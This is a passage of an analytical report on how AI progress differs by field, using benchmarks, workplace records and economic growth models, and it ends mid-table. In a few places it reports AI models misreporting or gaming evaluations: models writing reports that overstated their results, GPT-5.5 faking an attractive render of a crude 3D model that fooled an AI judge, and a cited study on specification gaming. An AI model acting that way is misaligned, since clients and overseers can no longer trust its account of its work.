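
Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks and scores others had published. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6, so individual results are rough.

| Field | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
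|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by time between failures | About 20 months |

Models were far worse at using a computer visually than at programming, although office workers find clicking through menus much easier than writing code. One possible reason is poor tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use tests, reported that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that poor tools were the whole explanation, because models also did badly on the other test, where they could read the code of web pages.

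Progress was roughly exponential or faster in every field where METR could measure it, and it was not clearly slowing in any of them. A low starting level causes a shorter delay when improvement is fast. If one field's time horizon is 50 times shorter than another's, it would reach the other's current level in about two years if it doubled every four months, but in more than nine years if it doubled every 20 months.

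A time horizon makes no sense for some skills. Models answered questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. The price of a freelance programming job also didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. A forecaster therefore can't assume that work that is long or expensive for people is also hard for AI.

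These figures are old, but METR still cited them for other fields when it updated its method page in May 2026. If computer use had continued to double every four months, its horizon would have grown from about two minutes in March 2025 to about an hour by November 2026, while the horizon for self-driving would have doubled once. Either field could have sped up or stalled since March 2025.

More recent evidence on the pace of AI progress comes mainly from fields where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three measures that focus on programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, which tests machine learning on unusual data. Models took that test without outside tools, a set-up that developers had not focused on in training. However, the test has a short history, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have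 sped up where correct answers are harder to verify.

### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tests were becoming too easy for models. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it needed new ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, includes results on much longer tasks and on some that a program cannot score.

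Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

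In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March she decided that this was much too low. The later figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so the two are not directly comparable.

Models did less well on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

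But even here the models had improved. A year earlier, METR had rated their designs for evaluations "clearly below the bar". Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar". These ratings seem to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was set below practical use, such as at a competent first draft. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

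### What this means for the feedback hypothesis

METR's results fit the claim that models improve fastest where their work can be checked quickly, clearly and with few resources. A developer can test a program within seconds, but may have to wait months to find out whether an evaluation gave researchers useful information. Models can now complete checkable tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, but they still have trouble producing one useful evaluation.

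The improvement in evaluation design casts doubt on the hypothesis's other claim, that these gains do not spread to other fields. Training on code may have made the models better at designing tests of code, as we would expect if the two tasks share methods. Alternatively, developers may have paid experts to rate research plans and trained the models on the ratings. METR's scores are consistent with both explanations, but only the first counts against the hypothesis.

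It is also unclear whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming or is simply at a lower level. Computer use, for example, was far behind software in 2025 but improving just as fast. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings, so it could represent slower, equal or faster progress. Testers need the same feedback to measure models that the models lack in training, so evidence is scarcest in the fields where the hypothesis predicts that models will struggle.

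Missing tacit knowledge could also explain some of the gap. METR's researchers know which evaluations they have already tried, what went wrong and what they want to learn next. A new hire without that background might also design something useless. The philosophical arguments are better evidence about feedback, because a reader needs little inside knowledge to judge them. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September, assessing Claude Opus 5.5 partly on a data set of rated conceptual arguments. But people's opinions are the only available standard in philosophy, so a low score may mean that a model reasons badly or that it disagrees with the raters.

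### What the tests leave out

Software tests also leave out much of the knowledge that makes experienced employees valuable. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that people and models start with the same information. It therefore compares a model with a new employee or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project. METR says its human completion times probably overestimate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job.

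A newcomer may need two hours to fix a fault that an engineer who knows the system could fix in half an hour. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of fixing it if the instructions include everything it needs to know. If it succeeds, it saves the employer half an hour of the engineer's time. If the instructions leave out what the engineer knows about the system, the model's chances may be much worse.

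Real work is also harder to score. For example, a program can pass every automatic test and still be hard to maintain. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates fell substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Test makers may have to score thousands of attempts, so they have good reason to prefer tidy tasks that can be checked automatically. But developers can use the same kind of check to train a model, so the tasks that are easiest to include in a benchmark are also among the easiest for models to improve at. METR suspects that this makes benchmarks easier than real work in the same field. It also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its nine benchmarks mostly didn't cover.

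In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

How much the gap between benchmarks and real work should change a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and calculates that benchmark-based time horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work. The ratio is uncertain because the benchmark figure was converted from the Epoch index, not measured by METR. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, performance on real work would lag benchmarks by about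 18 months.

If horizons for real work double more slowly than horizons on benchmarks, the lag between them keeps growing. Naam believes this is happening, based on a few months of company data. METR wrote in 2025 that it did not know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in their rate of progress, and benchmarks cannot settle that without records of what models do at work.

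## Paid work: trials and workplace records

In autumn 2025, two tests of AI on paid work gave very different results. In OpenAI's test, the best model matched or beat experienced professionals on 47.6% of tasks. In the other, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best AI agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. Both tests compared AI's output with a professional's, so the gap is some evidence of which kinds of work AI can do.

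### How the two tests work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to the United States economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. One task is to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices, and another is to turn two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or call it a tie.

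*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead used 240 whole projects that clients had bought from freelancers. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two with a third test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

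| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for models | Past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Professionals | An AI model with a marking scheme | Human evaluators |
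| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### Why the results were so different

The freelance projects took people four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but length is probably not the main reason for the gap. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents succeeded at least as often on the longer freelance projects as on the shorter ones, and therefore does not calculate time horizons for them. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of all, yet models did much worse on them than on GDPval.

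The kind of output seems to matter more. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, which models see a lot of in training. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects chosen so that evaluators could judge them by looking or listening, so most involve design, animation, sound or 3D models. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of it. Brand and Burnham think such projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details.

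A one-hour limit per project and a shortage of suitable software also held the agents back at first. Programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers they used. But when the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

Like METR's tasks, both tests are self-contained, with no client or colleague to consult. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer, who often knows little about a client's business, but less so for an employee. A score of 74% on GDPval therefore does not mean that a model could do 74% of someone's job. Brand and Burnham expect that models with very high scores would leave people in these jobs to plan, delegate and check the work.

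### Scores in 2026

By July 2026, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of the rise came from a better set-up, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. But Opus 4.8, with the same set-up and a smaller budget, scored only about half as high as Fable 5.

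AI is not yet cheap for this work, even at the best score. The testers allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. A client who paid that much for every attempt would spend about $950 per acceptable result ($150 ÷ 0.158), whereas the original clients paid an average of $600. The client would also have to identify the acceptable results. If the success rate doubled on the same budget, the cost would fall to about $475, so a fairly small improvement could make AI much more attractive.

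The most recent GDPval scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version put human experts at about 1000. If that still holds, judges should prefer the leading model's work to an expert's more than 99% of the time.

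That figure is hard to believe, and the use of AI models as judges probably explains it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate that people gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still poor at using 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI ratings are more useful for comparing models with one another than with people.

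Models have become better at using software since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The July results for the freelance projects may therefore understate what current models can do.

### Differences between occupations

GDPval scores varied widely between occupations. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professionals on about 80% of tasks for counter and rental clerks and about 70% for software developers, but on fewer than 20% for industrial engineers. Professionals graded 220 tasks, or five per occupation, so a single task could move an occupation's score by up to 20 percentage points. The ranking of occupations is therefore less reliable than the broad contrast between written and audiovisual work.

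Results on the freelance projects are similarly uneven. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. But they fail at some tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down the notes in a music recording or trying out a fast-moving video game.

Jobs also combine tasks of different kinds. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their research group, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Someone still has to find and fix the faults in a report that meets two thirds of an employer's requirements. If that means redoing the analysis, the model may save little time.

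### Articles at a trading firm

AI could also spread expertise by helping people do work outside their own field. Vendraminelli, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at IG, a British online trading firm. They asked 78 employees to plan and write articles of the kind that IG publishes on its website. The employees belonged to three groups:

- Web analysts, who write such articles as part of their job.
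- Marketing specialists, who do related work but don't normally write them.
- Technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose work is much further removed.

With AI's help, all three groups planned articles about equally well. The marketing specialists with AI also wrote them about as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists with the same tools did worse. The researchers conclude that people need some knowledge of a field to judge and improve what AI produces. The result resembles the difference between near and far transfer in the older experiments.

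The experiment covered one kind of article at one firm, and its AI tools are now out of date. It also measured people working with AI, so it does not show what AI could do alone. If a later model wrote a good article at the first attempt, the technology specialists could leave it unchanged, and the gap between the groups would probably disappear. The gap would remain in work where the first draft usually needs correcting and only someone with experience can see how.

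### AI research inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI also use it heavily, and OpenAI has published some of its own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in two parts, the first in September and the second in November. OpenAI looked at tasks that its researchers had handed to coding agents and estimated how often the agents finished them without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
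|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures with OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed what they asked the agents to do. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If 26% of the tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 72% of the tasks become routine, the rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

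The real agents almost certainly improved. According to OpenAI's September account, researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over the year, which would tend to lower the success rate. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of the doubling came from better models and how much from better choices about what to delegate.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

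This is surprising if quick feedback matters most, because programs are usually easy to test. One possible explanation is that this code has to work with a company's own chips and systems, and some faults appear only when many people use it at once. The tasks may also have been longer. Monitoring involves repeating the same checks many times, and problems with a run often show up in its measurements.

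Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents can pick up knowledge specific to one workplace. Researchers used to bring problems with the company's internal systems to other teams, some of which held regular help sessions. In 2026, attendance fell, one team stopped holding the sessions, and posts in a main support channel declined. Code, documents and error messages presumably contained enough of this knowledge for agents to use it, so it was tacit only in the sense that a newcomer would not have known where to look.

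People still supplied much of the judgement. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reported that agents did very little high-level planning. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks and computing power to become the main bottlenecks.

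The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

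### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested this advantage more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

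Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. This problem will recur, because a discovery works as a test only until it appears in a model's training data.

Fable 5 has produced new ideas under easier conditions. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Fable 5 found more original changes than earlier models such as Opus 4.8, which started from an older human solution and mostly adjusted its settings, for example by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

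Each training run in the contest takes only seconds and anyone can compare the times, so entrants get fast feedback and can try many unpromising ideas. A new method for training large models, by contrast, may look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, and every large experiment costs money. The same AI model may therefore be inventive in one kind of research and almost useless in another.

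### Mathematics

Mathematicians can test work with a proof-checking language such as Lean, which is even better than timing it. A program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model can run the same check while it works, so it can discard mistakes without waiting for a person to find them.

General-purpose models have made major progress under these conditions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026 and had a version in Lean the next day. The result also settled two other central conjectures in the same area.

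Earlier that month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version in Lean. The proof implies that, on the usual assumptions of computer science, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes an expert on the conjecture who said that the proof contains a completely new construction. This makes it hard to argue that models only recombine known techniques, at least in mathematics.

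Without an automatic check, errors in mathematical proofs can go unnoticed until after release. The Unique Games proof came out on 6 October with many other results, not all of which had formal versions. The next day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Even with a formal version, a person has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Proof checkers also can't determine which problems are worth solving.

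### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need more radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa 2025) reports that in 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

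AI has become good at some of that analysis. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each scan for half of them, as is usual. For the other half, AI first sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist could read the low-risk ones alone. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and no clear increase in false alarms.

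In 2025, radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the 50 hard cases in a test called Radiology's Last Exam, while trainees got 45% and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, got only 30%. About two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, so forecasts based on GPT-5's score may underestimate today's models.

But accuracy alone doesn't explain why employment held up. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI cut the time spent on images by 44%, the same percentage by which it cut readings in Sweden, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's day. If demand for radiologists' work then grew by about 19%, hospitals would need as many of them as before.

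Demand has been growing as populations age and doctors order more scans. Quicker or cheaper readings can also increase it, because doctors then request scans they would otherwise have skipped. Regulators also approve most AI products only for particular findings, and a hospital that let software diagnose patients alone would have to settle who is liable for a missed cancer. Radiology therefore supports the idea that some tasks hold back the automation of a whole job, but it is a poor test of whether AI can learn to read scans.

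### Robots

Robots are a better test of tacit knowledge, because people are bad at explaining how they grip or balance things. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) and described a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

That result is impressive but narrow, since a production line presents similar parts in similar places all day. At a 96% success rate, a line that handles 1,000 parts a shift would also need someone to fix about 40 failures, though some may only require picking up a dropped part.

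Progress extends beyond such trials to robot control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks control systems on many robot tests and reports that the best system's odds of beating an older one called π0 rose more than ninefold between August and November 2026, after rising only 2.4-fold in the previous year. The odds were 104 to 1 in November, so the best system's share of wins rose from about 92% to 99%.

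The share of tasks that robots can do is easier to interpret. On five tests that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then improved sharply. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model tested, completed tasks with a simulated humanoid in 61 of 100 attempts. This looks like the transfer that the strong reading of the fast-automation argument requires, where learning many fields makes a new one easier to learn. But developers may have trained these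 models on robot tasks without saying so.

Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that AI must be slow to acquire physical skills. A robot can detect within seconds whether it has picked up a part. The remaining difficulties include speed, cost and the variety of the real world, where a robot may have to handle a soft, wet or broken object unlike anything in its training.

### Scientists with too many ideas

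Many kinds of research have slower feedback than robotics or mathematics, because researchers have to grow cells, build equipment or follow patients. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Almost half used it every day.

But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the number of good ideas from 10 to 15 a month, it will still test only 10 a month and will have 60 untested ideas after a year.

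A backlog can still be useful, because a scientist with 15 ideas can test the ten most promising, and AI may help choose them or design cheaper experiments. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and does not measure whether their discoveries became better or more frequent. But it suggests that saving a scientist seven hours a week does not speed up the science by the same proportion.

### Comparing the fields

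The table below compares these records. Its entries for feedback and tacit knowledge are rough judgements, because nobody has measured either on a common scale.

| Field | Feedback | Tacit knowledge | AI's record in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Fast and exact | Low, except in choosing problems | Proved major conjectures |
| Delegated AI research tasks | Often fast | Moderate, much of it recorded | Finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help |
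| New methods for training AI | Often slow and costly | High | At best 15% of a human method's gain, among models that had not seen it |
| Freelance media projects | Fast, but depends on taste | High | Matched freelancers on 15.8% of projects |
| Radiology | From days to years | High, but partly recorded in images | Cut readings in a screening trial by 44%; demand for radiologists stayed high |
| Handling car parts | Fast and clear | High | 96% success in a proof of concept |
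| Experimental science | Often slow | High | Saved scientists nearly seven hours a week; backlogs grew |

The quality of feedback on a task predicts AI's progress fairly well. AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where checking is fast and exact, and it struggled to invent a training method that was expensive to test. The amount of tacit knowledge a task requires predicts progress less well. Handling objects depends heavily on skills that people can't describe, yet robots are improving quickly, and OpenAI's agents have learned to solve problems with systems that exist only inside one company.

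Some results don't fit either explanation well. Agents at OpenAI did far worse at writing serving code than at monitoring, although both tasks usually give some quick feedback. In freelance design, a client can judge a picture in seconds, but AI failed on most projects. Models may find it harder to learn from people's taste than from a proof checker, though Yin and colleagues' chat experiments showed that models can learn a good deal from people's preferences.

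The idea that a few slow tasks hold back a whole process fits radiology, OpenAI's research and the scientists' backlogs. It is less useful for predicting which tasks will be slow. OpenAI's researchers now rely on AI for work that used to be a bottleneck, such as finding faults in their experiments, and some credit AI with research ideas. Forecasters who identify a bottleneck should therefore also consider how quickly AI is improving at that task.

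### Regulation, liability, demand and priorities

Regulation and liability can slow automation even where AI is good enough. They are important in radiology but hardly affect freelance animation, which requires no licence. An animator's client can also reject bad work at little risk to anyone. The low automation rate for these projects is therefore mainly due to the agents' limited abilities, including how well they could use the software.

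Changes in demand can hide automation in employment figures, as they may have done in radiology. Employment may also depend on how people use AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found that employment trends across occupations were correlated with how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they used it to assist their own work. This correlation does not prove that AI caused the trends, but it suggests that two occupations could use AI equally often and still have very different prospects.

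Developers' priorities are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. AI companies employ many programmers and mathematicians, sell tools to software firms and want to speed up their own research. They would probably have put more effort into programming and mathematics than into animation even if all three had been equally easy to check. But quick feedback also makes training cheaper, so it may be one reason for these priorities, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

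Coding and mathematics both have reliable automatic checks, so Anthropic's strength in coding but not in mathematics is some evidence that developers' priorities matter independently of feedback. A stronger test would be for a developer to invest as heavily in a field with slow feedback as it does in coding. If models improved almost as fast in that field, the current pattern would mostly reflect what developers have chosen to work on. If they still lagged after several years of heavy investment, slow feedback would be the more likely cause.

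## Economic models, surveys and forecasting records

Most forecasts of transformative AI predict a date or a growth rate. To derive either from what AI can do in each field, a forecaster has to estimate when AI will be able to do each kind of task, then calculate how much the economy can produce while other tasks remain slow. Economists have a standard formula for the second step.

### How slow tasks limit output

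The formula is the **constant-elasticity production function**. For two groups of tasks, it is:

output = (a × A^ρ + b × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A and B are the amounts of the two kinds of work, and a and b are their weights, which add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. When σ is below one, the tasks are **complementary**, so extra work on one adds little output without more of the other. For example, a restaurant that cooks a hundred times faster will not serve many more meals if it can't wash the plates any faster.

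When σ is one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

output = 1 ÷ (a/A + b/B)

Suppose both kinds of work start at 1, so output also starts at 1. AI then makes 90% of tasks, by weight, a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Output rises to 1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1), or about 9.2. If AI speeds up only half of the tasks a hundredfold, output rises to just 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Making the fast tasks infinitely fast would add little, since the slow ones limit output to 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

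These figures assume that everyone keeps doing the same work. In the first case, 90 of every 100 workers start in the tasks that AI speeds up. If about 43 of them moved to the slow tasks and took their equipment with them, output would rise to about 28. In the second case, the best possible reallocation of workers and equipment would raise it to 3.3. But people can move only if they can learn the slow tasks, and a tax adviser can't become an electrician in a month. Narrow human expertise can therefore hold back growth, whatever turns out to be true of AI.

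Output also rises more if tasks can substitute for one another. The restaurant, for example, could switch to paper plates.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output when 90% of tasks become 100 times faster | Output when 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5, if workers and equipment can move | 28 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 63 | 10 |
| 2 | 83 | 30 |

Nobody knows the right value for the elasticity of substitution in an economy with advanced AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily whole economies have substituted machines for labour. Those estimates come from gradual changes in the past. If some tasks became almost free, firms would have much stronger reasons to redesign their work around those tasks, as factories eventually did with electricity.

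### From fields to dates

In a hypothetical economy, office work makes up 50% of tasks by weight, skilled work with slow feedback 40%, and hands-on care 10%. One forecaster expects AI to make office work a hundred times faster in 2028, skilled work in 2032 and care in 2042. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and nobody changes jobs, output doubles in 2028, reaches 9.2 times its original level in 2032 and reaches 100 times in 2042. A second forecaster expects all three kinds of work to speed up in 2028, and so predicts a hundredfold rise that year. The two forecasters agree about office work, but only the second expects transformative AI in 2028.

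Forecasters usually date the arrival of transformative AI by extending a trend, and the result depends on which field the trend comes from. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a calculation by a colleague at Epoch AI, who applied METR's time-horizon method to chess. The calculation implied that computers in the early 1990s could do tasks that take people hours or days.

The forecast date also depends on how reliable the AI must be. When the best model had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% success, Ho calculated that its horizon at 99% would be less than a minute. METR has too little data to support that figure, but a forecaster who requires 99% reliability will still get a much later date from the same trend than one who requires 50%.

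### Three models of growth

The economist Charles Jones calls slow complementary tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desk than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for weak links in American economic history. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and machines improve faster, by an estimated three percentage points a year at least. Automating a task therefore speeds up productivity growth in that task. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even though existing machines would have kept improving.

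These estimates depend on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to work this out from lists of tasks in each industry, and they call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap for private business as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of:

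(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Office work and other cognitive tasks account for perhaps a third of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, doing all of these cognitive tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.5, output would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

Over time, new ideas improve the machines, and machines take over more of the work of finding ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback at two speeds. If machines improve relative to people as they have in business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can do that. The result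 means that growth would run into some limit the model leaves out.)

These two futures differ because they assume different speeds of machine improvement, both based on past rates. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will probably come sooner than Jones allows for, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that the disagreement is largely about whether weak links are serious constraints. The two points are compatible, because a task stops being a weak link once AI can do it.

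Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also treats tasks as complementary but starts from AI development. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which together increase the stock of effective computing power. As that stock grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks. For each task AI can do, the model divides the computing power allocated to it by the amount one "digital worker" needs. If accounting gets a million units and each digital accountant needs 1,000, the economy gains 1,000 accountants. The extra output pays for more chips, which increase computing power again.

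Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about how easily workers change tasks. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. In the alternative, everyone is born with skills for one task and can never do another. Research on human expertise suggests something between the two, since people can retrain but usually have to learn most of a new field from the beginning.

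GATE's assumptions about AI's own expertise are much less cautious. The model leaves out the availability and quality of data, an omission that Epoch AI lists as a limitation. It can represent a field where nobody has recorded the skill, or where results take ten years, only as a task that needs more computing power. Once AI can do every task, people can manufacture labour, and growth depends mainly on how fast they build chips and other equipment. That result follows from the assumption that enough computing power will automate everything.

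*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives an estimate at the low end. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on each, about 14%, and finds that productivity rises by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. AI has less to learn from in harder tasks, where good decisions depend on context (the tacit knowledge limit) and there is no objective measure of success (the feedback limit).

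The low estimate comes mostly from the small share of tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of the inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu's inputs also describe what AI could do cheaply when the first experiments on office work came out, before models could finish tasks that take a person a day. The method is sound for small changes, but it can't show when AI will be able to do more.

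| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, all business | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines keep improving at their past average rate |
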